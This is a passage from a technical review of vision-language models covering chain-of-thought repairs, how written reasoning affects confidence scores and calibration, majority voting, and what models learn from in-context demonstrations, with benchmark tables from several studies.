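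The rationale is also less useful as a check on the answer, because the program selects its sentences to fit an answer the model has already given. For the sake of an explanation, a user might otherwise reasonably accept a method that is only as accurate as direct answering.

Resampling used 2.5 to 5 times as many tokens as chain-of-thought, plus 8 to 25 extra probability checks per question. It should therefore also be compared with other uses of the same computation, such as voting over several answers.

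### Structured descriptions and simpler rules

In the early tests by Mitra and colleagues, using a scene graph often worked better than both direct answering and free reasoning. Zhang tried a similar idea on seven open models. Before answering, each model filled in a JSON form listing the names and positions of two objects and stating which one was partly hidden and which was in front.

Nearly all the forms were valid. With them, five models regained 13.2 to 19.6 points of the accuracy they had lost through free reasoning on the Synthetic Depth drawings. But Qwen2.5-VL-3B still scored 13.2 points below its direct answers and InternVL3-8B 7.2 points below, and the largest gain any model made over its direct answers was 2.4 points.

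On the pairs of drawings with exchanged shapes, the models named the correct front object in only 49.6% to 72.6% of forms, compared with 50% for guessing. Most models favoured the lower shape. The form made the models state a relation clearly, but they often filled it in from the learned expectation that lower objects are closer.

Two other repairs did no better on average. One has a program ignore the model's conclusion and choose the option that matches the last relation in the rationale. The other tells the model to describe what it sees before reasoning, and Zhang tried two versions of it. The average differences from direct answering for the seven models were:

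| Repair | 1,600 questions about balanced drawings | Depth questions about photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Program reads the answer from the rationale | +4.0 points | −5.4 points |
| Describe first, version 1 | −4.2 points | −2.1 points |
| Describe first, version 2 | −4.5 points | −4.4 points |

The first repair helped on the drawings because models often stated the correct relation but then chose the wrong option. They rarely made this mistake on photographs, where the relation they wrote was usually less accurate than their direct answer. Testing the repair only on drawings would therefore have been misleading.

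Zhang also tried choosing between the direct and the reasoned answer according to how strongly the model favoured its direct answer. This raised scores by 1.1 to 2.5 points for four of the seven models on the main questions, but none of the changes was significant on 767 new questions.

### Training the answer step

Since none of these repairs made the model check the image when it answered, Zhang tried a small amount of retraining on Qwen3-VL-8B. The model received an image and one of its own rationales with the conclusion removed, and learned to give the correct answer for the image. The 5,040 training examples all used computer-generated scenes.

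The effect carried over to photographs. In the test with mirrored photographs and a fixed rationale, the image effect rose from 1.3 to 90.7 points. In a second version of the training, half the examples paired a rationale with an image that contradicted it. This raised the image effect slightly, to 93.4 points, but also made the model rely less on its text in general. When a grey image replaced the mirrored photographs, the model trained on the first version still followed the rationale 95.9% of the time, while the model trained on the second did so only 57.1% of the time.

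On the 2,850 main questions, reasoning had lowered the original model's accuracy by 3.0 points. After the first version of the training, accuracy with and without reasoning differed by 0.1 points. Retraining removed the harm in this one model, but written reasoning was still no more accurate than a direct answer.

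## How written reasoning changes a model's confidence

A system can become more reliable without becoming more accurate if it identifies and withholds doubtful answers. Models often fail to do this unprompted, as the tests with masked and blank images showed. Developers can instead compute a confidence score for each answer and reject answers that score below a threshold. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found that written reasoning makes one common kind of score worse, even where it raises accuracy. Checking whether several sampled answers agree works better on most tests, but it fails when the samples share an error.

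### Confidence from token probabilities

The simplest confidence score multiplies the probabilities that the model computed for the answer's tokens:

confidence = P(a₁) × P(a₂) × … × P(aₙ)

If a model writes "golden" with a probability of 0.9 and then "retriever" with 0.8, its confidence in the answer is their product, 0.72. With chain-of-thought, this score is P(a | I, p, q, r), the second factor in the earlier formula, so it also depends on the rationale.

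A useful score is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Welch and colleagues mainly use another measure, the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). A program rejects answers one at a time, starting with the least confident, and records how the error rate falls. PRR compares this curve with the curves for random rejection and for a perfect ranking, which rejects every wrong answer first:

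PRR = area between actual and random curves ÷ area between perfect and random curves

A PRR of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. AUROC and PRR measure only the order of the scores. A model can be overconfident about every answer and still rank its answers perfectly, so calibration needs a separate test.

### Higher accuracy, worse ranking

Welch and colleagues tested Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights, InternVL3-9B, and Qwen3-VL with 8 and 32 billion. They used questions that need outside knowledge (OK-VQA), visual mathematics (MathVista), expert-level questions shown entirely as images (MMMU-Pro-Vision) and photographs of cat and dog breeds (Oxford-IIIT Pet). The table shows how reasoning changed the results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

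| Dataset | Accuracy | PRR, token probability | PRR, agreement among ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 63.6% → 70.4% | 0.432 → 0.219 | 0.345 → 0.684 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 38.1% → 46.0% | 0.450 → 0.123 | 0.107 → 0.434 |
| OK-VQA | 55.9% → 52.1% | 0.525 → 0.241 | 0.436 → 0.478 |
| Pet breeds | 79.3% → 76.2% | 0.710 → 0.231 | 0.525 → 0.264 |

On MathVista, the model got more questions right, but its token probabilities became about half as useful for finding the wrong answers. The PRR of token probability fell in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. The reasoning model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking reached 80.3% accuracy on MathVista with a PRR of 0.011, so its token probabilities were almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

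### Agreement with the rationale

Welch and colleagues call the cause "implicit answer conditioning". The rationale has usually determined the answer before the model writes it, so a high probability shows mainly that the answer fits the rationale, whether or not the rationale is true. In one example, a model answered "3 inches" both with and without reasoning, when the correct answer was 2, but it was more confident with reasoning. In Zhang's twin pictures, the answers themselves had shown the same dependence on the rationale.

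To test this explanation, Welch and colleagues masked every exact mention of the answer in Qwen3-VL-8B's rationales and recomputed the answer's probability. As a control, they masked the same number of random tokens. They used only questions where the rationale mentioned the answer, which left 3,900 on OK-VQA.

| PRR of token probability | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 0.498 | 0.522 |
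| With rationale | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Answer masked in rationale | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

The answers were the same in the last three rows, so the differences cannot come from the model getting different questions wrong. Masking the answer recovered 94% of the loss on OK-VQA, which is strong evidence for the explanation, but only 21% on MathVista. A mathematical rationale can determine an answer without stating it, for example through the last equation, so some of the effect may remain after masking. Random masking also clearly worsened results on MathVista, which makes that test harder to interpret.

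Confidence was lower with longer rationales, so length does not explain the higher confidence. On MathVista, the probability of the final answer rose during the rationale at nearly the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong.

### Ten answers to one question

The alternative is to have the model answer the same question several times, with a new rationale each time:

agreement = samples that give the most common answer ÷ all samples

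This works better because it takes account of the different rationales a model might have written. The overall probability of an answer is a sum over all of them:

P(a | I, p, q) = Σ P(r | I, p, q) × P(a | I, p, q, r)

The token probability after one rationale covers only one term of this sum. Ten samples give a rough estimate of the whole.

Suppose a model writes ten rationales about the earlier photograph of three cups on a kitchen table. Seven end with the answer 3, two with 4 and one with 2, so agreement is 70%. A system that requires 80% agreement would decline to answer, although the most common answer is right. In a second photograph, a window behind the table reflects one of the cups, and the model counts the reflection as a fourth cup in nine of ten rationales. Agreement is 90%, so the system gives the wrong answer. The rationales are not independent evidence, because they all come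 from the same model and the same image.

In Welch and colleagues' experiments, reasoning raised the PRR of agreement for all four models on OK-VQA, MathVista and MMMU-Pro-Vision, but lowered it for all four on the pet photographs. Recognising a breed takes a single visual judgment, so the rationales may repeat the same misreading.

Without reasoning, agreement among a model's sampled answers is often uninformative because the answers hardly vary. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) sampled ten answers per question from twelve open models with 2 to 72 billion weights. On multiple-choice questions, the ten answers had only 1.4 to 2.3 different meanings on average. This probably explains why agreement had a PRR of only 0.107 for Qwen3-VL-8B's direct answers on MMMU-Pro-Vision.

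A developer who can turn reasoning off should also compare agreement with the token probability of a direct answer, which needs one short output instead of ten long ones. In Welch and colleagues' results, the direct token probability had the higher PRR in 13 of the 16 combinations. But PRR leaves out accuracy, which reasoning sometimes raises. Another of their measures includes it: the share of all questions that a system answers wrongly, averaged over every possible threshold. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the results were:

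| Dataset | Direct answer, token probability | Reasoning, agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 26.4% | 21.5% |
| OK-VQA | 16.7% | 17.1% |
| Pet breeds | 5.6% | 10.0% |

The ten rationales were worth including on the two datasets where reasoning raised accuracy, but they nearly doubled the share of wrong answers on the pet photographs.

Seifi and colleagues measured the share of questions a system could answer while keeping its error rate at or below 20%. The best single method, a refined version of agreement that compares the meanings of ten samples, reached 46%, leaving more than half the questions unanswered. The models were right 61% of the time on average, so a method that ranked every correct answer above every wrong one could have reached roughly 76%. Seifi and colleagues conclude that no method is ready for safe deployment.

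### Majority voting

Majority voting, or self-consistency, samples a model several times and gives the most common answer, which can differ from the answer in a single sample. If each sample is independently right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority of nine is right 90% of the time. If all nine always agree, voting leaves accuracy at 70%. Tong, Hou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Diversity Matters* that the gain shrinks as the samples become more correlated.

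In tests of seven open models on six sets of multiple-choice questions, voting over 16 sampled answers often raised accuracy by less than one point with direct answering and by 2 to 4 points with chain-of-thought. Larger models such as Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained least because their answers varied least.

Usman, Ayub and colleagues (2026), in *VisConf*, found similar or slightly larger gains in three small models, averaged over MathVista, MMMU-Pro and MMStar:

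| Model | One rationale | Vote of 8 | Vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 48.5% | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 56.6% | 61.0% | 61.8% |
| Gemma4-E2B | 47.3% | 49.9% | 50.4% |

Most of the gain came from the first eight samples. Correct answers are sometimes in the minority, so Usman and colleagues also gave more weight to rationales that had high token confidence and showed more attention to the image. This added an average of one point over simple voting. It added 12 points where 13 to 15 of InternVL3-8B's 32 samples were right.

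*Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues, 2025) includes direct answering, which these figures omit. On MathVista, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 68.3% answering directly, 69.7% with one rationale and 79.6% with voting, 11 points above direct answering. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 80.1%, 84.8% and 84.4% with the same three methods, so voting added nothing to a single rationale. The percentages imply a sample of only 211 questions.

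On 162 MMBench questions, most of which test perception, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 132 right when answering directly, 128 with one rationale and 140 with voting across rationales. Gemini got 128, 138 and 139. Ahmadpour and colleagues suggest that voting cannot help when every rationale starts from the same misreading of the picture.

Saluru (2026), in *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering*, found such shared errors in a much stronger model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with thinking set to high, answered each of 172 questions about short videos three times. The majority vote scored 77.4%, compared with 78.5% for an ordinary single run. The difference is only two questions, but it gives no sign that voting helped.

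The problem is clearer in a larger set of 1,001 questions, where the three runs disagreed on 207 and the best run got about 330 wrong. Even if the best run missed all 207, at least 123 of the 794 unanimous answers (15%) must have been wrong. Disagreement was still a useful warning, because overall accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.4% when Saluru sent those 207 questions to Claude Opus 4.8.

### Uncertainty in the rationale

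Repeated sampling is expensive, so a score from a single output would be more practical. *When Thinking Hurts* compares the average uncertainty (entropy) of the answer's tokens with that of the rationale's tokens. The models answered 1,000 yes-or-no questions from POPE's adversarial setting. The AUROC values show how well each score separated false "yes" answers, which are hallucinated objects, from true ones:

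| Model | Answer uncertainty | Rationale uncertainty | False "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct (no rationale) | 0.899 | – | 51 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.492 | 0.647 | 34 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 0.716 | 0.759 | 35 |
| InternVL3-8B, where it wrote a rationale | 0.602 | 0.608 | 17 |

Answer uncertainty predicted errors very well in the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL, but no better than chance in the reasoning version. The two versions have different weights, which could explain part of the difference, but the result agrees with Welch and colleagues' experiments on a single model. Answer uncertainty still predicted errors in GLM, so whether it loses its predictive value depends on how developers train a model.

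Rationale uncertainty did better in Qwen and GLM but had no meaningful advantage in InternVL3, which wrote a rationale for only half the questions. A missing rationale was a more useful warning in InternVL3, because 13.1% of the "yes" answers without one were false, compared with 6.0% of those with one.

The samples are so small that an AUROC of 0.647, calculated with 34 false answers, could easily be off by 0.1 in either direction. Some of the answers counted as false may also be correct, because about eight of POPE's 500 "no" labels would be wrong at the error rate that Neuhaus and Hein found.

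The paper also tests a gate for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The system declines when the model reaches no clear answer and when the rationale is among the longest fifth. Accuracy rises from 71.0% to 93.8%, at 62.7% coverage. Per 1,000 questions, this looks like a drop from 290 errors to 39, with 373 questions unanswered. But in 221 of the 290 cases the model had given no clear answer, so only 69 were wrong answers:

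| System | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking version, no gate | 710 | 69 | 221 |
| Thinking version, with gate | 588 | 39 | 373 |
| Ordinary version, no gate | 874 | 126 | 0 |
| Ordinary version, 80% coverage | 753 | 47 | 200 |
| Ordinary version, 63% coverage | 609 | 21 | 370 |

Rejecting the long rationales removed 30 wrong answers and 122 right ones. The ordinary version, scored by answer uncertainty, made about half as many errors at the same coverage. For questions this simple, turning reasoning off worked better. The gate also misses errors the model makes quickly. In 11 of the 34 false "yes" answers, the rationale was less uncertain than in a typical correct "yes".

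### Confidence stated in words

Users who cannot see token probabilities can ask a model how confident it is. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, did this with ten models, which all reasoned first. They measured calibration by sorting the answers into ten groups by stated confidence:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

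An error of 0.3 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 30 percentage points on average. Results for five of the models on expert-level questions, factual questions and mathematics were:

| Model | MMMU-Pro | Visual SimpleQA | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.047 | 0.085 | 0.111 |
| o4-mini | 0.174 | 0.069 | 0.327 |
| o1 | 0.245 | 0.145 | 0.447 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.321 | 0.275 | 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.392 | 0.371 | 0.580 |

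Most models were badly overconfident. The two exceptions, o3 and to a lesser extent o4-mini, can manipulate images while they reason, for example by zooming in. Xuan and colleagues think this ability is why the two models' confidence is more accurate. But OpenAI has not published how it trained them, and they differ from o1 in other ways too. Running o3 with its image tools switched off would be a better test of this explanation.

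The table leaves out MathVista because the accuracies reported for it look wrong. Xuan and colleagues report 50.0% for o3, which is lower than Usman and colleagues found for a 3-billion-parameter model. If the scoring rejected correct answers, it also made the models look more overconfident than they were.

A two-stage prompt helped a little. The model first described the image and stated its confidence in the description, then answered the question. On IsoBench, a set of mathematics, science and game problems, the prompt lowered Qwen2.5-VL-72B's calibration error from 0.431 to 0.365 and raised its accuracy from 53.7% to 57.0%.

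Stated confidence can have low calibration error and still not help in choosing which answers to reject. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Seifi and colleagues found an AUROC of only 0.60 for stated confidence. They got 0.71 when they showed the model its own answer and measured the probability that it would call the answer true, and this method worked better in larger models.

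Although token probabilities depend too much on the rationale, a model's stated confidence seems to depend on it too little. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of Qwen3-VL-4B's rationales on mathematics questions. The model's stated confidence hardly changed in about 40% of cases when they replaced the description of the picture, and in 58–72% when they replaced the answer. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me recheck" had no consistent effect on it. In one case, the model expressed doubt six times, gave a wrong answer and rated its confidence at 9 out of 10.

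Training a model to state better-calibrated confidence did not solve this. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains Qwen3-VL to rate its perception and its reasoning separately. The 8-billion-parameter version had a calibration error of only 0.081. Yet when Yang and colleagues replaced the picture description in the 4-billion-parameter version's rationales, its confidence hardly changed in 82–90% of cases, about twice as often as before the training. Visual hallucination was the most common cause of the trained models' high-confidence wrong answers.

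## What models take from examples in the prompt

Demonstrations often raise a vision-language model's score on ordinary image questions, but much of the gain seems to come from learning the test's answer format. Several small models caption pictures about as well when researchers black out the images in the demonstrations. Some larger models can learn an invented name or a hidden rule from a few pictures. The evidence on hallucination is limited, and most of it comes from models released in 2023.

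### Frozen and Flamingo

Frozen, which Tsimpoukelli and colleagues presented in 2021, was an early system that could learn from pictures in its prompt. They kept the weights of a trained language model fixed, hence the name, and trained only a vision encoder to turn images into input for it. *VL-ICL Bench* (Zong, Bohdal and Hospedales, 2024) describes one of the tests. Frozen saw a few pictures labelled with invented names for kinds of object, such as "dax" and "perpo", which it could not have learned in training, and then had to name the object in a new picture.

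DeepMind's Flamingo followed in 2022. Its developers kept the language model and the vision encoder fixed and added attention layers that let the language model use information from the images. They trained it partly on web pages where text and images alternate, which resemble a prompt with several demonstrations. DeepMind did not release the model, so much of the later research uses OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS, two open model families with the same basic design.

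### Choices in building a prompt

More demonstrations give a model more information, but their images take up space in its context window. LLaVA models use 576 tokens per image, so eight demonstrations and a new picture need 5,184 visual tokens, which exceeds the 4,096-token context window of some versions.

A developer can select demonstrations at random or retrieve those most similar to the new question. For retrieval, an encoder turns every stored example into a vector, and a program picks the ones whose vectors are closest to that of the new picture, with or without its question. Li (2025), in *Advancing Multimodal In-Context Learning in Large Vision-Language Models with Task-Aware Demonstrations*, compared several methods on nine datasets, with four demonstrations per prompt. The average scores for five models included:

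| Choice of demonstrations | VQAv2 (general questions) | OK-VQA (outside knowledge) | Hateful Memes | CLEVR (simple drawn scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 57.9 | 49.9 | 75.7 | 41.5 |
| Similar image | 58.4 | 48.6 | 70.7 | 38.6 |
| Similar image and question | 59.9 | 51.9 | 74.4 | 37.4 |
| Li's trained selector | 64.7 | 57.8 | 79.8 | 46.6 |

Choosing demonstrations with similar images beat random selection on only four of the nine datasets, while matching both the image and the question beat it on seven. Li's selector, a small network that chooses and orders the demonstrations, performed best on all nine. It picks each demonstration based partly on those already selected. *Provoking Multi-modal Few-Shot LVLM via Exploration-Exploitation In-Context Learning* (2025) similarly treats selection as a search for a good combination, because demonstrations affect one another.

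The order of the demonstrations can matter because some models tend to repeat the answers in the last few. Researchers therefore often put the demonstration most similar to the query last. Zong and colleagues compared this order with its reverse and a random order on three tasks, and the results usually differed by only a few points.

The balance of answers matters for a similar reason. If 12 of 16 demonstrations are answered "yes", a model can learn to prefer "yes" without learning anything about the pictures. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, balanced the answers to rule this out.

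Finally, each demonstration can include a rationale, so that the set D contains (Iᵢ, qᵢ, rᵢ, aᵢ) instead of (Iᵢ, qᵢ, aᵢ).

### Tasks that are clear without demonstrations

*Mimicking or Reasoning* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides tasks by whether they make sense without demonstrations. The question "What does the sign say?" is clear on its own, but only solved examples can show whether the question mark in a picture of "2 ? 7" stands for plus, minus or times. Most practical uses are like the sign question, in that demonstrations may help but a capable model can manage without them.

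In the first experiment, the demonstrations came either from the same dataset as the question or from a different dataset with the same type of task. OpenFlamingo improved steadily with more demonstrations from the same dataset, but gained little or nothing from those in the different dataset. If it had been learning how to answer questions about pictures, both kinds should have helped.

A more likely explanation is that demonstrations from the same dataset show the model which answer format the scoring program accepts. The program compared each answer with a list of accepted ones, and it rejected a correct answer from OpenFlamingo that had two words instead of one. Zong and colleagues had found the same problem in VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people, where "I don't know" counted as wrong if the expected answer was "Unanswerable". When they had a language model judge answers by their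 meaning, zero-shot scores rose and the benefit of demonstrations almost disappeared.

Two newer models show a less consistent pattern. These accuracies are for randomly chosen demonstrations, with TextVQA and OK-VQA as the two datasets:

| Model and questions | No demonstrations | 16 from the same dataset | 16 from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS2-8B, TextVQA | 64.6% | 67.5% | 68.6% |
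| IDEFICS2-8B, OK-VQA | 56.5% | 58.0% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, TextVQA | 79.1% | 78.1% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, OK-VQA | 54.1% | 54.9% | 53.3% |

On TextVQA, IDEFICS2 gained as much from OK-VQA demonstrations as from TextVQA's own, while Qwen2.5-VL gained almost nothing from either. Huang and colleagues conclude that Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy does not grow with the number of demonstrations, but their results include an exception. On OK-VQA, its accuracy rose to 59.1%, five points above zero-shot, when the prompt included 32 similar questions retrieved from OK-VQA, but fell to 48.6% when the 32 questions came from TextVQA.

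Similar questions often have similar answers, so retrieval may have put the right answer, or one close to it, in the prompt. Counting how often the correct answer appears among the demonstrations would help test this. Huang and colleagues show individual cases in which a model copied an answer, but not how common copying is.

### Fourteen models and five datasets

The main experiment in *Mimicking or Reasoning* covers 14 models, from Qwen2.5-VL-3B to Gemini 2.0 Flash, with one, two, four or eight demonstrations. Huang and colleagues compare each model's zero-shot score with the best of its four few-shot scores, which favours demonstrations because the highest of four noisy scores tends to be too high.

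Even so, demonstrations improved on zero-shot in only 31 of 66 combinations of model and dataset. The method of scoring seems to matter a great deal:

| Datasets | Scoring | Combinations in which demonstrations helped |
|---|---|---|
| TextVQA, OK-VQA | Match with accepted answers | 16 of 24 |
| A-OKVQA, ScienceQA, M³CoT | GPT-4o mini as judge | 15 of 42 |

The datasets also differ in content, so this comparison alone does not prove that format is the cause. The results for Llama-3.2-11B are stronger evidence that it is. With demonstrations, the model's accuracy rose from 53.9% to 74.6% on TextVQA and from 20.1% to 44.0% on OK-VQA, but it gained at most 1.3 points on the three datasets scored by a judge. If the demonstrations had made the model that much better at understanding pictures, it should have improved more on those three datasets too.

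All four InternVL2.5 models did worse with demonstrations on all three of those datasets. Their developers had already trained them on most of the datasets in the experiment, so demonstrations had less to add.

Gemini 2.0 Flash did better than the paper's overall conclusion suggests. It improved in five of its six comparisons on the datasets with a judge. On M³CoT, its score rose from 71.4% to 74.7% with thinking. Huang and colleagues treat Gemini as similar to the open models because its gains were inconsistent, but a more capable model may be able to use demonstrations that smaller ones cannot.

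### Demonstrations with rationales

An answer alone tells a model little about how to solve a problem, so Huang and colleagues added reasoning to the demonstrations. For reasoning models, they used this procedure:

1. The model receives each demonstration's image and question, and writes its own rationale and answer.
2. A program puts these rationales and answers into the prompt, in the format the model was trained to use.
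3. The model receives the new question and writes a rationale and an answer.

On M³CoT, this worked better than demonstrations with answers only:

| Model | No demonstrations | Eight, answers only | Eight, with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-R1 (3B) | 53.1% | 50.6% | 52.9% |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 67.9% | 66.8% | 68.6% |
| LLaVA-CoT (11B) | 56.3% | 42.3% | 51.0% |

Adding rationales to answer-only demonstrations raised LLaVA-CoT's accuracy by almost nine points, but it was still five points lower than with no demonstrations. The answer-only demonstrations had probably led the model to skip some of its usual reasoning, and the rationales only partly corrected this. As with the repairs for chain-of-thought, whether the rationales helped depends on the baseline.

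If models learned from the rationales, better rationales should help more. Huang and colleagues removed demonstrations that the model had answered wrongly and, separately, had the models write rationales based on those in the datasets. These changes raised or lowered VL-Rethinker-7B's accuracy by at most about 1.4 points. InternVL2.5-4B-MPO was an exception. Removing the wrong demonstrations raised its accuracy on M³CoT by 3.0 to 7.3 points, though it stayed below its zero-shot score of 64.5%.

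Demonstrations similar to the question helped the ordinary version of Llama-3.2-11B on three datasets, but hurt LLaVA-CoT, the reasoning model based on it. Huang and colleagues suggest that ordinary models copy patterns from similar answers, but that the rationales for similar questions can differ too much to be copied this way. They did not test this explanation directly.

Some researchers conclude that current models do not truly learn from demonstrations. For tasks that are clear without examples, the results also fit the simpler explanation that the models already know what to do and have little left to learn. Their failures often come from misreading the picture or lacking a fact, and eight solved examples are unlikely to fix either problem.

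### Controls for imitation

Researchers can find out what a model uses from its demonstrations by removing or changing one part at a time:

| Control | What the researchers change | What an unchanged score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled answers | They exchange the answers among the demonstrations | The model used the format or range of answers, but not which answer belongs to which picture |
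| Blacked-out or swapped images | They replace each demonstration image but keep its text | The model did not need what those images show |
| Text-only demonstrations | They remove the images | The text was enough |

Shuffling the answers in the examples is more informative when the model cannot identify the task without those examples. Suppose the examples show two dogs with the answer "2" and five birds with the answer "5", and shuffling swaps the answers. A model that still counts three cats correctly may be ignoring the false answers because the question alone is enough for it to do the task. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues found that shuffling hardly affected small models' answers, even on pictures that contradicted the models' learned expectations.

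Li used related controls to separate recognising a task from learning how its inputs lead to its answers. In one condition, Li gave every demonstration the same question or answer, copied from a randomly chosen demonstration. In another, the questions or answers came from a different task, so a demonstration might pair the instruction "describe the whole image" with a short answer to another question. Li concludes that, for OpenFlamingo and Qwen2-VL-7B, recognising the task matters more than learning from the individual pairs, and that the questions matter more than the answers. This fits the finding in *Mimicking or Reasoning* that rationale quality has small effects.

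*Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?* (2023) found that the images in the prompt's examples had minimal effect and the text mattered much more. Images were still useful for choosing which examples to include.

*What do vision-language models see in the context?* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, October 2025) extended these tests to seven models with up to 9 billion weights. The models wrote captions for photographs, and each prompt included the most similar photographs from MSCOCO as examples, with captions written by people. The researchers scored the models' captions with CIDEr-D, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches human captions. Most models scored about the same when black rectangles replaced the example photographs. Two versions of InstructBLIP scored higher with the rectangles on two of the three datasets.

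Removing the images had more varied effects. The LLaVA models and one version of InstructBLIP did better with captions alone, while the base version of Idefics2 did much worse, especially with few demonstrations. Replacing the images with black rectangles also removes all information about the photographs, so the loss of information cannot explain that drop. Dos Santos and colleagues attribute the drop to the unusual format, because Idefics2 was trained on documents in which images and text alternate.

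These results leave open the possibility that the models can use demonstration images. The retrieved captions described photographs similar to the new one, so a model could take much of its description from them. A task in which the text contains no clues to the answer is a better test.

### Attention and instruction tuning

dos Santos and colleagues also measured where five of the models directed their attention. In prompts with five demonstrations, Idefics2 and the LLaVA models concentrated on the opening text and on the end of the prompt, which contains the new image, the instruction and the caption so far. LLaVA-Next-Interleave paid very little attention to the demonstration images. InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B did the opposite, attending mainly to images and ignoring the captions, yet it was one of the models that improved on two datasets when the images were black.

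Part of the neglect may come from instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests by imitating good responses. dos Santos and colleagues compared Idefics2 before and after this stage. The tuned version was less sensitive to the wording of the prompt and wrote much better captions when given no demonstrations. But it gained less from demonstrations and, when given them, scored about 20 CIDEr-D points below the base version. Its attention was also low in the middle of the prompt, where most of the demonstrations are.

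Zong and colleagues found a similar but weaker trend in Qwen-VL and IDEFICS, where the versions without instruction tuning benefited slightly more from additional examples. This evidence comes from three small or medium-sized model families. Companies tune nearly all commercial models to follow instructions, but there seem to be no published comparisons of these models before and after that tuning.

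Training on documents with several images seems to help models use demonstrations. In the captioning tests, models trained this way generally improved with more demonstrations, while those trained on single image-caption pairs got worse. LLaVA v1.5's score fell to zero with eight or more demonstrations. However, it uses 576 tokens per image, so eight demonstrations would have exceeded its context limit, which alone could explain the drop.

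### Tasks that only demonstrations define

VL-ICL Bench contains tasks in which a model has to learn something from the prompt. Zong and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 on six tasks with text answers:

- Invented names: the demonstrations assign a made-up name to each of two kinds of object, and the model names a new picture.
- Hidden operator: the demonstrations show sums such as "1 ? 3" with the answer 4, and the model works out what the question mark means.
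- Hidden operator, split: the same task, with each number in its own image.
- Counting rule: the model receives a scene and an attribute such as "colour: red", and has to discover that the answer is the number of matching objects.
- Same kind: made-up words indicate whether two pictures show the same kind of object.
- Text in a box: the model copies the text inside a red rectangle.

The table gives zero-shot accuracy and then the best accuracy with any number of demonstrations:

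| Task | GPT-4V | LLaVA-OneVision-72B | LLaVA-Next-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names | 0% → 78.0% | 0% → 98.7% | 0% → 37.2% |
| Hidden operator | 24.0% → 92.0% | 33.3% → 75.6% | 10.6% → 10.6% |
| Hidden operator, split | 36.0% → 74.0% | 38.3% → 47.8% | 13.9% → 13.9% |
| Counting rule | 6.0% → 42.0% | 0.5% → 42.3% | 0% → 25.2% |
| Same kind | 0% → 58.2% | 0% → 70.3% | 0% → 0% |
| Text in a box | 39.3% → 50.0% | 48.5% → 51.7% | 24.7% → 24.7% |

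A model's score can rise from zero without the model connecting the words with the pictures. In the naming task, a model could learn the two possible names from the text and pick one at random, which would be right half the time. Unlike LLaVA-Next, GPT-4V and LLaVA-OneVision did much better than that, so they must have used the demonstration images. On the "same kind" task, choosing randomly between the two made-up words would also score 50%, and GPT-4V scored only slightly higher, at 58.2%.

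The operator task gives the clearest evidence that a model can learn a rule from the examples. GPT-4V answered 92% of the questions correctly. The instructions name addition, subtraction and multiplication as the options, so a model that always used the same one would get about a third right.

Invented names make the task harder because the model can't rely on what it already knows. With the objects' real names, GPT-4V scored 48% without demonstrations and up to 90% with them. A test with real names makes it hard to tell how much the model learned from the prompt and how much it already knew.

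Adding demonstrations did not always help, and sometimes accuracy rose with the first few and then fell. Zong and colleagues therefore also calculate efficiency, which is the area between a model's accuracy curve and its zero-shot level, as a share of the largest possible area. LLaVA-OneVision's best score on the split operator task was 9.5 points above zero-shot, but its efficiency was only 2.8%, so most of the gain disappeared at other numbers of demonstrations.

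One study replaced the images in three tasks with text to separate learning a rule from reading a picture. For the counting task, the text listed the objects and their attributes. With text, accuracy rose faster and more consistently as the number of demonstrations increased. The models could apparently learn many of these rules, but had trouble learning them from images. Text also uses far fewer tokens, which may account for some of the difference.

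Chain-of-thought did not reliably help. Zong and colleagues had Qwen-VL-Chat and InternLM-XComposer2 write out how the demonstrations were related before answering, which improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others. Model size had a more consistent effect. Among three versions of LLaVA-OneVision, only the one with 72 billion parameters improved on every task when given more demonstrations. The 0.5-billion and 7-billion versions fell below random guessing on two tasks.

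A second dataset, TrueMICL, also requires information from the demonstration images. *True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context* (2025) reports that models tend to neglect these images and imitate the text, and that ordinary tests don't reveal this because they can be solved without the images. A small amount of further training that shifted attention towards the images substantially improved the results. Most of the models tested in VL-ICL Bench are now more than two years old, and frontier models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

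### Invented objects

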